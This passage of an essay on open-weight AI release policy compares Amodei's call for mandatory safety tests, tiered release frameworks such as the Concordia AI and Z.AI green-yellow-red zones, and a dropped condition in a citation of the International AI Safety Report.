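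Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, instead of a ban. He says the tests should show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He is arguing for measuring the size of effects before deciding on release, but he gives no numbers either. He doesn't say what level of risk would be too high, or whether greater benefits would justify accepting more risk. He also accepts that the tests would have to be worldwide, including in China, since a model that fails in one country could otherwise be released in another.

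Both sides have commercial interests. Open models increase demand for Microsoft's cloud computing and Nvidia's chips. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models would benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that rules in the name of safety could protect the largest companies from competition. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which effects are larger.

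In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model, whatever happens, and deal with catastrophic risks. This is right if even one possible model would be too dangerous to publish, but it doesn't show that any existing model is. He goes further and calls frontier open-weight models unsafe in a way that nothing can fix. On a strict reading, that is also a claim about the sign of the effects, since it doesn't say how unsafe the models are or what benefits people would give up by keeping them closed.

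### Releasing models by tiers

Many proposals set different rules for different open models. Özcan and colleagues recommend basing how openly each model is released on its risks and on how well its developer has shown it can control them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a similar system with stricter conditions for more advanced models. China may be moving in this direction. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect developers there to release basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive for use inside the country.

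The most detailed proposal comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November, sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because the remaining risk is acceptable even if people remove the safeguards.
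- In the yellow zone, the developer should limit access, for example to approved researchers, or release the model in stages.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

To choose a zone, developers should consider what an expert could make the model do, who might use it, where it will run and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model might therefore be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable later, once defences improve. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3. Security partners tested it first, other users then got access over the internet, and Z.AI published the weights last.

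Tiers account for the size of a harm, which the July letter doesn't. But they mostly work like a fixed threshold, and the zone definitions leave out the size of the benefit. Tse and colleagues say elsewhere that developers should weigh the added risk against the added benefit, though they don't explain how a large benefit would change a model's zone.

Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. This makes sense when the best closed models are fairly safe. But if closed models became dangerous two years ago, an open model one year behind them is dangerous too. The size of the gap indicates how much a release adds to what the best models can do, but is a poor guide to how much harm the release could cause without a closed developer's safeguards.

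### A sentence that lost its condition

Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the claim that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk of publishing the weights. They say their framework is about frontier open-weight models, those close to the most capable in existence.

In the original sentence, Bengio and colleagues say that the benefits may outweigh the risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and that this also depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. For a harmless model, the possible loss is small and the likely benefit is usually enough to justify release, so deciding by the sign of the expected effect is safe. Tse and colleagues drop both conditions and apply the conclusion to the models most likely to be dangerous, whose worst outcomes matter most.

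The mistake has a limited effect on their framework. They add that the benefits don't by themselves determine whether a developer should publish a particular model, and their zones would still rule out a release that crossed a red line. But a reader who saw only the shortened sentence would wrongly think that a scientific review had found the balance for frontier models to be probably favourable.

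A larger difference is that Tse and colleagues, unlike Greenblatt, leave loss of control out of their list of risks from open weights. They say there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases this danger more than releasing the model in closed form, though some of the red lines they adopt cover it. Greenblatt thinks open weights reduce the danger at first and increase it later, and his whole case for publishing dangerous models depends on that early reduction. If he also left out loss of control, he would be left with 100,000 expected deaths a year and ordinary benefits that he considers too small to justify them.
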